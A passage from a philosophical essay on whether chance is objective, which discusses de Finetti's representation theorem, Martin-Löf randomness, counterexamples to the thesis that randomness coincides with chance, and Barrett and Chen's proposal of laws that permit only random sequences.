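De Finetti thought that his representation theorem made objective chance unnecessary. One person might believe that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and spread credence over the possible values. Another might not believe in chances but have exchangeable credences with the same weights. They would give every string the same credence, update in the same way and accept the same bets. De Finetti concluded that talk of an unknown chance is only a way to describe the second person's credences, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this view. It has supporters among statisticians and philosophers, but Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti’s Gambit*, says that it hasn't been widely accepted and that science textbooks generally ignore it.

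Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) defended this view in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that when a doctor says a treatment has a 60% chance of success, we don't have to suppose that the treatment has a property called chance. On their account, doctors began with exchangeable credences about patients and have seen enough results to concentrate the weights near 0.6. Herrmann et al. object to identifying chance with long-run frequency because we never reach the long run and some events happen only once. They are also suspicious of adding a physical tendency, or propensity, to a world that often looks deterministic.

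In the comments, a reader, TAG, replied that a probability can be in our heads and in the world at once, so evidence for subjective probability isn't evidence against chance. Another reader, quiet_NaN, pointed out that removing chance from quantum mechanics tends to make the theory more complicated. Herrmann largely agreed. He answered that de Finetti's theorem shows that ordinary statistical reasoning can do without chances, not that there are none. He also said that some versions of quantum mechanics make chance fundamental. His claim about the theorem is much weaker than the post's title suggests, but it is all that the theorem supports.

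A reader called cubefox raised a different problem. If probability is only degree of belief, nothing seems wrong with someone who gives a perfectly symmetrical coin a 10% probability of landing heads. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) answers this kind of worry by arguing that subjectivism doesn't permit just any belief, because coherence is a strong condition and exchangeability makes the law of large numbers a theorem about the agent's own credences. This doesn't fully answer cubefox, because an agent who puts all the weight on a bias of 10% has coherent, exchangeable credences and will keep them however the coin lands. To criticise this agent, a subjectivist needs a further norm, such as keeping an open mind about the bias.

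The subjectivist also has to say when credences should be exchangeable. Another commenter observed that our credences about coin tosses are exchangeable only given certain background knowledge, and wouldn't be if we knew how each toss began. A believer in chance can say that we treat the tosses alike because they have the same chance of landing heads. The subjectivist can say only that we know of no relevant difference between them, which justifies the credences but doesn't explain why the frequencies are stable.

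Martin-Löf randomness suggests a position between the two. An exchangeable agent is already certain that the outcomes will have a limiting frequency and will be random for the corresponding bias. Both are facts about the outcomes rather than the agent. Barrett and Chen use this certainty to derive a version of the Principal Principle. An abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford's Jowett Society (2025) describes a range of intermediate views. On these views, the chances are the probabilities in the best summary of the actual outcomes, but which summary is best depends to some degree on the agent's inductive assumptions.

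## How to decide whether random outcomes happened by chance

The Commonplace Thesis holds that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. If we somehow knew that a sequence of outcomes was Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, the thesis would let us conclude that the outcomes happened by chance. Antony Eagle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, argues that the thesis is false in both directions. If he is right, we need to know more than the outcomes to tell whether chance produced them. His argument would also be a problem for von Mises's theory of probability, which identifies chances with frequencies in random sequences.

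Chance belongs to a process and Martin-Löf randomness to a sequence, so the thesis needs to link the two. The encyclopedia considers a refined thesis that an outcome happens by chance if and only if repeating the trial often enough, under the same conditions, would give a random sequence that includes it. The thesis refers to hypothetical repetitions because someone could toss a coin once and then melt it down, and the outcome could still happen by chance without belonging to an actual random sequence.

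The refined thesis depends on trials that never take place. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that if a coin lands by chance, there is no fact about how it would have landed on a toss that nobody made. A defender can answer that we only need to know what kind of sequence would result, and that a fair coin produces a random one with probability one. But an event with probability one can still fail to happen, so the sequence might not be random.

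### Chance without randomness

A fair coin could land heads on every toss, forever. Each toss would have happened by chance, and presumably the whole sequence would have too, but that sequence, 1111..., isn't random for a fair coin.

The defender can reply that the refined thesis concerns what would happen, not what could. If we tossed a fair coin forever, it could land heads every time, but it wouldn't. This reply works on a reductionist theory of chance, where the pattern of outcomes fixes the chances. If a coin lands heads forever, its chance of heads is then close to 1, so it isn't fair. But if chances don't reduce to outcomes, endless heads is compatible with the same history and laws as any mixed sequence. It is then hard to see why a mixed sequence would occur rather than endless heads, unless a law of nature forbids endless heads.

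The encyclopedia also gives a finite example, in which a fair coin lands heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The record is compressible, so it isn't random. The probability of such a result is about 4 in 10^38, although the encyclopedia says it could "quite easily" come about by chance. No example of this kind can be both likely and clearly non-random, because a fair coin is so unlikely to produce a highly compressible record. One possible exception still refutes the thesis, because it is an "if and only if" claim. Reductionism does less to defend the thesis here. If thousands of similar coins land heads half the time, the best summary of the outcomes will give this coin a chance of 1/2 too, however its own few tosses turn out.

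The compression criterion has trouble with events that can happen only once, because their outcomes form very short strings. A self-delimiting program has to mark its own end, so even a very orderly short string may need a program longer than itself. The criterion therefore counts all sufficiently short strings as random. We could decide that none of them are, but nothing in the outcomes would justify treating some short strings as random and others not. Yet some unrepeatable events happen by chance and others don't. The encyclopedia's example is the death of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The timing of his death may have been a matter of chance, but the fact that he died was not. If all short strings are random, his death is random even though it didn't happen by chance. If none are, any unrepeatable event that does happen by chance is not random. Imagining repetitions helps with a coin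 tossed once, but it is unclear what it would mean to repeat the Big Bang under the same conditions.

The defender can answer the many apparent counterexamples that involve biased coins or dependent trials by testing each record against the measure that describes the process. For example, sunny days tend to follow sunny days, so a long weather record contains 11 and 00 more often than 10 and 01. It fails the fair-coin tests even if each day's weather happens by chance, so it should be tested against a measure that includes this dependence. This approach even works for a pseudorandom generator whose seed is chosen by chance. If there are 2^k equally probable seeds, each possible output has probability at least 1/2^k, which is more than zero. The output therefore passes every test for this measure even though a short program can print it, just as the all-0 sequence passes every test for its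 Dirac measure.

The philosopher of physics John Earman objects that this reply conflates two ideas: disorder, which we can find in a sequence without knowing where it came from, and agreement with the probabilities of the process that produced the sequence. If we use "random" for the second, randomness is more closely linked to chance, but we have to specify the probabilities before asking whether a sequence is random.

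### Randomness without chance

The digits of Omega are random, though their values are hardly a matter of chance. Philosophers often use deterministic chaos as a physical example of randomness without chance, and the simplest model is the baker's map.

Imagine a square of dough. At each step, we stretch it to twice its width and half its height, cut it down the middle, and put the right half on top of the left. We follow one point in the dough, writing 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. The point's position at each step determines its position at the next.

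The record is easiest to understand if we write the point's horizontal position in binary. The first digit is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. Each step removes this digit and moves the others one place to the left. The record therefore lists the digits of the starting position, so a point that starts at 0.1011... gives 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. If the point starts at 1/3, or 0.010101... in binary, the record alternates forever. But nearly all starting positions give Martin-Löf random records, because the positions that do have a total length of 1. Landsman (2023), in *Typical = random*, notes that a record running infinitely far into both the past and the future fixes the point's exact position, even though each entry is only left or right.

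A Bayesian who spreads their credence evenly over the starting positions couldn't distinguish this process from a fair coin by reading the record. Every string of n outcomes has probability 1/2^n under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1, however many outcomes we see. To find out whether the outcomes happened by chance, we have to examine the process. We could, for example, start it twice from almost the same position and check whether the early outcomes agree.

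One reply is that the chance lies in the starting position, but the example doesn't need a chance process to pick that position, since the point may simply have been there. The encyclopedia gives a different answer, that the reply would make at most the first outcome chancy because each later state follows from the one before. That seems too quick, because a chance process that picked the starting position would have picked all its digits.

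A more promising reply is that chance is compatible with determinism. Reductionists such as Barry Loewer argue that the best summary of a deterministic world can include probabilities. An exact description of a random record is about as long as the record itself, while "these outcomes behave like fair coin tosses" is short and informative. The main objection is that if the next outcome has a 1/2 chance of being 1, then both 1 and 0 should be possible given the laws and the history so far, but in a deterministic world only one of them is. So the baker's map refutes the thesis for anyone who thinks that chances require open possibilities, but reductionists can reasonably deny that it refutes the thesis.

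Real systems are more complicated than the baker's map. In most closed mechanical systems, motion from some starting states stays within a limited range of states forever. Open chaotic systems, such as Edward Lorenz's model of atmospheric convection, behave more like coin tossing if we observe them coarsely and at long enough intervals.

Another example has neither determinism nor chance. The philosopher John Norton showed that Newton's laws allow a ball resting on top of a dome of a certain shape to stay there forever, or to start rolling at any moment without a cause. The laws give no probabilities for when it will start. We can't give every second the same probability either, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Suppose we set up the ball repeatedly, wait five seconds each time, and write 1 if it has moved and 0 if it hasn't. The record could be random for a fair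 coin even though the laws give neither outcome a chance, not even zero. A reductionist can reply that such a record would itself make the chance 1/2, but the counterexample stands if chances have to come from the laws of motion.

Copying a table of random digits seems to be a simpler case. The RAND Corporation published one in 1955, and researchers have used such tables to choose samples. The digits are disorderly, but they were already settled when the book went to press. Chances change with time, although the randomness of a record doesn't. Even if the digits happened by chance when RAND first produced them, as a defender may say, the chance that the next digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1 by the time we open the book. Similarly, before anyone draws from an urn of n balls, each ball has a 1/n chance of coming out last, but once only one ball is left, its chance is 1.

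The defender can give a better reply using the refined thesis. If the trial is "read the first digit on page 50", repeating it gives the same digit every time, so the resulting sequence isn't random. The record is disorderly only if the trial is "read the next digit". So whether the table is a counterexample depends on how we describe the trial.

### What randomness implies about one outcome

The same difficulty arises for any individual outcome, because an outcome can count as random only by belonging to a random sequence, and it belongs to many sequences. In the encyclopedia's example, Lizzie tosses a coin on Tuesday. Her toss belongs to the sequence of all coin tosses, the sequence of tosses by Lizzie and the sequence of tosses on Tuesdays, and these may not all be random. If the coin landed heads, the toss also belongs to the sequence of all tosses that landed heads, which is 1111...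 and therefore not random.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects probabilities too if we identify them with frequencies. Suppose that 1% of 40-year-old men die within a year, but 2% of those who smoke and 0.5% of those who run. A man who smokes and runs belongs to all three groups. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but here the smokers and the runners may be equally narrow, and we may have no figures for men who do both. Wesley Salmon recommended a class that no relevant property divides into groups with different frequencies. But that is close to requiring a random sequence in von Mises's sense, so his advice can't help us decide which sequence an outcome must belong to in order to be random.

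Von Mises concluded that single events have no probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* quote his view that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". This avoids the problem, but it makes it hard to explain why chance should guide credence. If a coin is biased 2/3 towards heads, our credence in heads on the next toss should be 2/3. The Principal Principle explains this only if that toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. De Finetti's followers can explain it without chances, using exchangeable credences and a long record of earlier tosses, so this isn't a decisive argument against von Mises. His own account of dice is a bigger problem for him, because he called the probability of a 6 a physical property of a die and its setup, analogous to the die's mass. A die thrown only once still has a mass, so it seems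 it should have this property too.

Von Mises was right, though, that a random sequence doesn't determine the chance of a single outcome. Suppose we change the fair-coin measure only by giving 1 a probability of 0.9 on the millionth toss. This multiplies the probability of any set of sequences by at most 1.8 and divides it by at most 5. We can therefore turn a test for either measure into a test for the other by dropping its first few sets, as we did earlier with a mixture of two coins, so exactly the same sequences are random for both measures. Even from the whole infinite sequence, we can't tell whether the chance of a 1 on the millionth toss was 0.5 or 0.9. To do that we need a further principle, for example that identical trials have identical chances.

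We also have to put the outcomes in order. A sequence that is random for a fair coin contains infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so we could list the same outcomes as 010101..., which isn't random, or as 110110110..., where the frequency of 1s is 2/3. Successive tosses of one coin have a natural order, but radioactive decays in distant galaxies may not. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first.

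These rearrangements depend on knowing the outcomes. If a program rearranges the tosses using only their positions, for example by swapping each odd toss with the next even one, a sequence that is random for a fair coin stays random. This is because the rearrangement turns each test into another test with the same probabilities, and a program can still list its sets. Even if no program can carry out the rearrangement, the result is random with probability one as long as we choose the new order without regard to the outcomes. So rearrangement is only a small problem for a statistician who fixes the order in advance. It is more serious for a theory on which the outcomes determine the chances, because outcomes with no natural order might then have no definite chances.

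### Whether the definition is circular

We can't say whether a sequence is Martin-Löf random until we have a measure. Landsman describes the order as "some prior probability measure first, Martin-Löf randomness second". Von Mises wanted to define probability using randomness instead. If a measure is already a statement about chances, defining chance by Martin-Löf randomness is circular.

The compression criterion seems to avoid this problem, because it mentions only the lengths of programs and strings. But Landsman points out that this is a special case of a theorem that covers any computable measure. In general, the shortest self-delimiting program for the first n outcomes must have at least

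−log₂(probability of the first n outcomes) − c

digits, for some constant c. For a fair coin, the first term is n, which gives back the original criterion. For a coin that lands 1 three quarters of the time, a string of 1,000 tosses with 750 1s has a first term of about 811. If the shortest program for this string has 811 digits, the string is as complex as we should expect from the biased coin but far too simple for a fair one. So the original criterion does assume a measure, the fair-coin one.

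We can define a measure without believing in chance, because a measure is only a mathematical function that assigns numbers to strings. We can define the fair-coin measure by assigning the same number to all strings of the same length. For other measures, we can posit the function and then test the sequence against it. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, describes Martin-Löf's criterion in roughly this way, as a test of a hypothesis about probability. This is no more circular than assuming a mass for a planet and checking whether the planet moves as it would with that mass.

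This answer is enough for testing hypotheses about chance. Someone who wants to define chance by randomness also has to say which measure gives the chances, because a sequence can be random for some measure without having happened by chance. For example, the binary digits of π are random for the Dirac measure that makes them certain, but nobody would say that they happened by chance. According to the encyclopedia, every sequence is random for some measure, which could make the inference from randomness to chance trivial.

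If we allow only computable measures, some sequences are random for none of them. For each computable measure, we can design a test in which every set contains a continuation of every string, because a program can always find continuations as improbable as we like. We then build a sequence in stages, each time taking one computable measure and one number n and extending the string so far until it is in the nth set of that measure's test. There are only countably many such pairs, so we can cover them all, and the resulting sequence fails a test for every computable measure. Requiring a sequence to be random for some computable measure therefore excludes some sequences, although the example of π shows that this requirement isn't enough for chance.

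If we restrict the choice further, to Bernoulli measures with computable biases, at most one candidate remains for any sequence. We could then define the chance of a 1 as the probability that this measure gives it. The definition wouldn't be circular, but we would need a separate reason to treat the trials as independent and equally biased. A reductionist can say that they are independent and equally biased according to the simplest adequate summary of the outcomes. Someone who thinks that chances exist in addition to the outcomes will say that the definition identifies good evidence for a chance but not the chance itself.

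### Randomness as unpredictability

Eagle bases a different account of randomness on how scientists use the word. Biologists describe mating as random with respect to blood group, and statisticians choose random samples. Eagle argues that a concept suited to these uses must apply to single events, be compatible with determinism, help to explain and confirm theories, and let experimenters produce random sequences when they need them. Martin-Löf's criterion applies only to infinite sequences, and no program can produce a sequence that meets it for a fair coin.

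On Eagle's account, an event is random for a predictor who uses a given theory if knowing the current state of the system makes no difference to its probability. To test this, we compare the event's probability given the theory alone with its probability given the theory and everything the predictor can observe. The next toss of a fair coin is random in this sense, because the probability of heads is 1/2 whether or not we know the earlier results.

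In the baker's map, whether an outcome is random depends on what the predictor knows. Someone who can see only which half of the square the point is in learns nothing about the next outcome, so that outcome is random for them. Someone who knows the first ten binary digits of the horizontal position knows the next nine outcomes, but the tenth is random for them. To predict each further outcome, they must locate the point twice as precisely.

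This account suits experiments well. The statistician Ronald Fisher imagined testing a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She gets eight cups, four of each kind. The order must be unpredictable to her, but the experimenters need to know it. On Eagle's view, the order is random for her but not for them. A pseudorandom generator would be good enough to set the order, provided she couldn't work out its output.

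But this account is inconsistent with the idea we started with, that a mixed string of tosses is more random than a run of heads. If a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, every toss was unpredictable, so the whole string counts as random. Eagle accepts that a random process can produce a very regular record, but says this is unlikely.

On Eagle's account, randomness also depends on who is predicting. Almost everything would be random for a fungus, and perhaps nothing would be for a being that knew every particle's position and could calculate without limit. Eagle replies that this doesn't make randomness a matter of opinion, because a predictor's abilities are objective facts and tests can show which theory predicts best.

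The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested a harder case, a chess opponent so much better than you that you can predict only the most obvious moves, though the moves surely aren't random. Eagle answers that you already believe your opponent is following a plan, and that you may come to understand the moves afterwards. He also says that the relevant predictor is a community that includes your opponent, who can predict the moves. This seems right about chess, but it makes the account harder to apply. Before we can call an event random, we need to know what a whole community could predict with the best theory suited to it, even if nobody has found that theory yet.

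The definition also has technical problems. Andy Egan pointed out that if a process has only one possible outcome, that outcome counts as random, because its probability is 1 both before and after we observe anything. Eagle considers this exception harmless and says we could remove it by requiring at least two possible outcomes. The weather is a more important case. Suppose that sunny and rainy days are equally common, and that each day has an 80% probability of being like the day before. If today is sunny, the probability of sun is 80% tomorrow and about 50.3% in ten days. It never reaches exactly 50%, so on a strict reading of the definition, no future day's weather is random. The encyclopedia's notes describe a looser version in which a system is unpredictable to the extent that what we can learn about its past is nearly irrelevant to its future.

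The Commonplace Thesis still fails, because tomorrow's weather may happen by chance and still be partly predictable, and a deterministic chaotic system may be unpredictable without any chance. In the later *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle acknowledges that the 2005 account explained unpredictability only in terms of credence and said little about how random phenomena justify our credences about them.

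## How to state a law of chance that allows only random sequences

One counterexample to the Commonplace Thesis was a fair coin that lands heads forever. Every toss happens by chance, but the sequence isn't random. *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws* (Barrett and Chen 2023) proposes laws of nature that would block this counterexample by making endless heads impossible. The usual law for a fair coin states that the tosses are independent and each has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. The paper's starred law instead requires the sequence of tosses to be Martin-Löf random relative to the fair-coin measure.

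The usual law permits every sequence, even endless heads, because an event with probability zero can still happen. Barrett and Chen call a world "maverick" if its limiting frequency differs from the chance or its outcomes follow a simple pattern. The starred law makes maverick worlds impossible. It still permits every finite beginning, even a million heads, because no finite beginning affects whether an infinite sequence is random. We can write a similar law for any computable measure, such as the one for a coin with a 90% chance of heads.

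### Producing outcomes or constraining histories

Barrett and Chen consider two readings of the starred law. On the generative reading, a chance process produces the tosses one at a time, and the resulting sequence must be random. This requires an unusual kind of chance, because heads is possible on every toss, whatever happened before, but the process can't produce heads every time.

On the constraining reading, the law only separates possible complete histories from impossible ones, and doesn't produce any of them. Barrett and Chen prefer this reading, partly because it also works for deterministic laws. Newton's law of gravity, for example, permits some complete histories of the planets and excludes others. Someone who thinks that laws govern the world then needs only one account of governing. The usual law for a fair coin doesn't fit that account, because it excludes no history.

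The constraining reading also works where there is no chance process. In Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and their starting positions determine every measurement result. To get the right statistics, physicists assume that the starting positions are typical relative to a measure given by the quantum state. The philosopher David Albert suggested imagining that God chose the positions by a genuinely probabilistic procedure. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* replaces this picture with a starred law that requires the starting positions to be Martin-Löf random relative to that measure.

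In a toy version, we measure the spins of an endless supply of particles, one after another. The result is "up" if the particle started in the top half of a small region and "down" if it started in the bottom half. If the starting positions follow the digits of a random sequence, the results match those digits, so the frequency of "up" approaches 1/2. But someone who knew the exact positions could choose a direction for each measurement that made every result "up". The guarantee therefore covers only series of measurements that a program could specify, which should include any experiment we can describe and repeat.

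A constraint on whole histories makes outcomes depend on one another. Suppose we toss two coins in distant galaxies forever, write down their results alternately, and apply the starred law to the combined sequence. The second coin can't match the first on every toss, because the combined sequence would then fail the earlier test for matching pairs, but nothing travels between the coins to prevent it. This is strange if we think of tosses as separate events, though the dependence never appears among finitely many of them. Even if we knew every outcome except ten, the starred law would permit all 1,024 possibilities for those ten.

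### What evidence can settle

If the usual law is true, a fair coin could land heads forever, and someone who saw the entire sequence would wrongly conclude that the coin was certain to land heads. The starred law is more closely tied to the evidence. No sequence is random for two different computable biases, so a complete sequence would refute the starred law for every bias but one. But we only ever have a finite record, which is compatible with the starred law for every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so in practice nobody could tell the starred law from the usual one.

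Starred laws also raise new questions that evidence can't settle. A law could require only Schnorr randomness, and, as Barrett and Huttegger argued about quantum outcomes, we couldn't tell from any finite record which kind of randomness we had. The predicted frequencies approach 1/2 in either case. But if the law is meant to separate possible histories from impossible ones, the two versions put the boundary in different places, and nothing obvious favors either.

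In the previous section, we changed the fair-coin measure by giving 1 a probability of 0.9 on the millionth toss, and exactly the same sequences were random for both measures. A starred law based on the altered measure therefore permits the same histories as the original. As constraints they are the same law, but it seems we should have different credences about the millionth toss depending on which one we accept. Barrett and Chen count the measure as part of the law's content, which distinguishes the two laws, but not by the histories they permit.

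### Lewis's Big Bad Bug

Barrett and Chen also claim that starred laws solve a problem for reductionist theories of chance. On David Lewis's best-system account, the chances are the probabilities in the summary of the world's whole history that best balances simplicity, strength (how informative it is) and fit (how probable it makes the actual history). *Best System Approaches to Chance* (Schwarz 2014) illustrates this with a world of ten coin tosses, 0111000011. A fair-coin theory gives this history a probability of about 0.001, while a theory with a 90% chance of 1 gives it about 0.000006. A third theory, which gives 1 a probability of 2/3 after another 1 and 1/3 otherwise, fits better, at about 0.002, but is more complicated.

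This account conflicts with the Principal Principle. The fair-coin theory gives ten 1s in a row a probability of 1/1,024, but if ten 1s occurred, the fair-coin theory wouldn't be the best summary. Someone who knows that it is the best summary can therefore be certain that the tosses won't all be 1s, yet the principle requires a credence of 1/1,024 that they will all be 1s. Philosophers say that the chances undermine themselves, and Lewis called the problem the "Big Bad Bug". In a passage that Hoefer (2018) quotes in *“Undermined” Undermined*, Lewis says he could tolerate undermining as "merely peculiar", but not a contradiction.

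Lewis and Ned Hall independently proposed a repair, the New Principle. If f is a possible chance function and E is any evidence, then

C(A | f gives the chances, and E) = f(A | f gives the chances, and E).

In the example, both sides now give ten 1s a value of zero, but the tosses are no longer independent. Suppose that a chance of 1/2 means that exactly five of the ten tosses are 1s, which leaves 252 of the 1,024 histories. After four 1s in a row, only one of the remaining six tosses can be a 1, so our credence that the fifth will be a 1 falls to 1/6. As Schwarz points out, Bayesian inference from outcomes to chances usually assumes that the tosses are independent given the chance.

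Gordon Belot argues that undermining forces reductionists to change the chances themselves and assign zero to the histories that are ruled out. Hoefer replies that the theory still assigns every history a chance of 1/1,024, and that only our credences have to change.

For an infinite sequence of tosses, the starred law leads to no contradiction. It makes endless heads impossible, so our credence in endless heads should be zero, and the fair-coin measure also assigns it zero. But the usual law leads to no contradiction here either. Undermining causes a contradiction only if a history that would change the chances has a positive chance, and no single infinite sequence does under the fair-coin measure.

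The starred law does better if an unusual beginning could change the best summary. Suppose a coin lands heads on its first million tosses and then behaves like a fair coin. A theory that gives heads a chance of 1 on those tosses fits far better than the fair-coin theory, and might replace it despite being slightly less simple. A million heads has a positive chance under the fair-coin theory, so the contradiction would return. With starred laws, we can add "the first million tosses land heads" to the summary without replacing anything, because the starred law permits that beginning. Lewis allows a summary to contain particular facts, but doesn't count them as laws.

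A starred law can't completely avoid the problem in finite histories, where it is worst. If a law for a world of ten tosses forbids ten heads, our credence in ten heads should be zero, but the fair-coin measure gives it 1/1,024. Any law that forbids some strings of fair-coin tosses has this problem. Such a law also conflicts with the principle that whatever has a positive chance is possible, which many philosophers consider part of the idea of chance. Barrett and Chen therefore defend only an approximate Principal Principle for finite histories, which they say we may regard as a version of the New Principle.

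### Doing without a measure of fit

Lewis measured a theory's fit by the probability it gives to the entire history. If the tosses never end, every Bernoulli theory with a chance strictly between 0 and 1 gives the actual sequence probability zero, so all such theories fit equally badly. Lewis hoped that infinitesimal probabilities would break the tie. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that they don't reliably rank the theories correctly. He proposed comparing the probabilities that theories give to a carefully chosen set of truths about the history.

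Starred laws avoid this problem because each is true or false of a sequence. If the sequence is random for a fair coin, the starred law for a fair coin is true and the starred laws for other biases are false. We can then choose among true systems by simplicity and strength alone, as we would with deterministic laws.

But fit still matters in finite histories, because there a starred law has to allow some difference between the frequency and the bias. For W tosses, Barrett and Chen suggest a tolerance of √(ln W / W), which is about 0.083 for 1,000 tosses. Schwarz's article mentions a world with 517 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the sequence is disorderly enough, it satisfies the starred law for every bias from about 0.434 to 0.600. Simplicity may favor 1/2, but we already decided how good the fit must be when we chose the tolerance.

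### Deriving credence in the next toss

The starred law restricts whole sequences and says nothing about the next toss. In a paper of October 2025, Barrett and Chen connect the two by adding an assumption about the agent. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the agent's credences, given the starred law, are exchangeable.
2. By de Finetti's theorem, the agent's credence in a string with s heads and n − s tails is then an average of θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s) over the possible biases θ. The weights in this average are the agent's credences about the limiting frequency of heads.
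3. The starred law entails that the limiting frequency is 1/2. A coherent agent who supposes that a law is true gives credence 1 to everything it entails, so the credence that θ = 1/2 is 1.
4. All the weight is therefore on θ = 1/2, and the credence in each string of n tosses is (1/2)^s × (1/2)^(n − s) = 1/2^n.

Credences in strings determine credences in all other events, so the agent's credences given the law are the fair-coin measure. The credence that the next toss will land heads is 1/2, and earlier results don't change it. For example, the credence in any particular series of results for tosses 100 to 200 is 1/2^101, whether or not the agent has seen the first 99 tosses. Barrett and Chen count evidence as admissible for an event if, under the fair-coin measure, the evidence has positive probability and doesn't change the event's probability.

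The agent therefore treats the tosses as independent, even though the law makes whole sequences of them depend on one another.

### Why the argument isn't circular

The Principal Principle doesn't follow from the rules of probability, so any derivation needs another premise, and that premise may be a version of the principle itself. With the usual law, the same derivation would stop at step 3, because the law assigns probability 1 to a limiting frequency of 1/2 but doesn't entail it. To continue, we would have to assume that an event with a chance of 1 deserves a credence of 1, which is an instance of the Principal Principle. With the starred law, we need only logic and coherence.

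Barrett and Chen add that their argument needs both premises. De Finetti recommended exchangeable credences without believing in chance, and an agent can accept the starred law without having exchangeable credences. The argument seems to avoid circularity, but only for starred laws. Someone who accepts the usual law thinks that a fair coin could land heads forever, and the argument gives them no reason to have zero credence that it will.

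Best-system theorists have another way to explain the Principal Principle. If the chances summarize the actual outcomes, knowing the chances tells us something about the outcomes. But Schwarz, in *Are recalcitrant worlds less probable?*, shows that this explanation also needs an assumption about priors. Suppose that heavier coins land heads more often, and that a simple formula relating weight to chance is the best summary of two different histories. One history fits the formula closely and the other only loosely, though no simple formula fits it better. The principle then requires our prior credences in the two histories to have exactly the same ratio as the probabilities the formula gives them.

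Schwarz thinks that a rational prior should favor the more regular history, but says that justifying the exact ratio would take much more work. He prefers to let chances apply only to local events and to accept an approximate principle. Barrett and Chen's assumption of exchangeability also restricts the ratios between credences, since it requires equal credences for strings with the same number of heads.

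### When order matters

Exchangeability is too strong an assumption for sequences like the weather, where each outcome depends on the one before. Barrett and Chen extend the result to Markov exchangeable credences, in which the credence in a sequence depends only on its first outcome and the number of each kind of transition. A theorem like de Finetti's shows that suitable credences of this kind are mixtures of processes in which the probability of each outcome depends only on the previous one.

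Their example is an agent who isn't sure whether order matters, and whose prior therefore combines a mixture over biases with a mixture over these Markov processes. Learning the starred law for a fair coin rules out all processes with real dependence and reduces the mixture over biases to the fair-coin measure. A starred law could instead require the sequence to be random relative to a process in which the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. Learning that law would rule out the mixture over biases, and the agent's credence in sun tomorrow would be 80% after a sunny day and 20% after a rainy one, whatever happened earlier.

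### Error bounds for finite histories

Suppose that the whole world contains only W tosses. There is no standard definition of a random string, so Barrett and Chen stipulate a starred law with two conditions:

- The frequency of heads is within ε of 1/2, where ε = √(ln W / W).
- The shortest self-delimiting program for the whole string has at least W − z digits, where z = √W.

If W is 2^100, or about 10^30, then ε is about 2^(−47) and z is 2^50. A fair coin would break this law with a probability of at most about 1 in 10^60.

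An agent who starts with exchangeable credences loses exchangeability on accepting this law, because it forbids 1010...10 but permits disorderly strings with the same number of heads. Barrett and Chen show that little changes if we restore exchangeability by averaging over all reorderings. They then use a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman to approximate the averaged credences about the first k tosses by a mixture of Bernoulli measures. Every bias in the mixture is within ε of 1/2, so they can replace the mixture with the fair-coin measure. For any string of k tosses, the three steps give

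|credence − 1/2^k| ≤ 2^(−z)/p + 4k/W + kε,

where p is the fair-coin probability that the law holds, which here is almost 1. (Strictly, the first term should use the share of non-random strings among those with a given number of heads. That makes the term larger, but it is still negligible here.)

The bound is about 2^(−47) for the first toss, so the agent's credence in heads is within about 7 × 10^(−15) of 1/2. The bound is about 2^(−37) for strings of 1,024 tosses. As W grows, all three terms shrink to zero, which gives the exact result for infinite sequences.

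The bound is much less informative for long strings, because it limits the absolute error. The fair-coin probability of a string of 1,024 tosses is 1/2^1024, so an error of 2^(−37) would be vastly larger. From 42 tosses on, the bound is larger than the probability and doesn't rule out a credence of zero. After 100 tosses, the agent's credence in heads on the next toss is a ratio of two such small credences, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it is near 1/2.

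We would need to bound the relative error, which seems achievable. For example, if a coin's bias is within 2^(−47) of 1/2, the probability it gives to any string of 1,024 tosses differs from the fair coin's by at most about one part in 2^36. The other two steps would also need relative bounds.

### How much depends on exchangeability

An agent can accept the starred law and still be 99% confident that the next ten tosses will all land heads, while treating every later toss as fair. Because the first ten outcomes don't affect whether a sequence is random, these credences give probability one to sequences that satisfy the law. They are also coherent, so only a requirement of exchangeability rules them out.

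Barrett and Chen defend exchangeability as a precise form of the assumption that nature is uniform. Scientists routinely assume that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's, and on this view they need no special justification. *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry* accepts that exchangeability is a weak assumption if it means only that our evidence about the experiments is symmetrical. But exchangeability combined with subjective expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, also implies complete confidence that the experiments are identical, which is hard to justify if we have little evidence about them.

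Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, objects that rational credences shouldn't be exchangeable at all, because exchangeable credences miss patterns such as alternation. After 20 alternating tosses that start with heads, he thinks the next is more likely to be heads. He suggests that defenders of de Finetti could set aside a finite list of fixed patterns and look for symmetry in the remaining credences. The starred law does something similar, because it excludes the hypothesis that the coin alternates forever.

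But it doesn't exclude a coin that alternates for a million tosses and then behaves like a fair coin. If an agent gives this hypothesis a credence of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise treats the coin as fair, then after Schwarz's 20 tosses the agent will be more than 99.9% confident that the next toss will land heads. That seems reasonable, but the agent's credences given the starred law aren't exchangeable.

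Barrett and Chen also say, citing Zaffora Blando, that two Bayesians who accept the same starred law are guaranteed to reach agreement. Her work concerns agents with limited computing power, and the claim is false without such a restriction. An agent could divide their credence equally between the fair-coin measure and the hypothesis that the tosses will follow the digits of Omega. Omega's digits are random, so this agent is certain that the starred law holds. If the tosses do follow Omega, the agent will become nearly certain of each outcome in advance, while an agent with exchangeable credences will stay at 1/2. A restriction on computing power rules out the first agent, because no program could calculate their credences.

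### Frequency does most of the work

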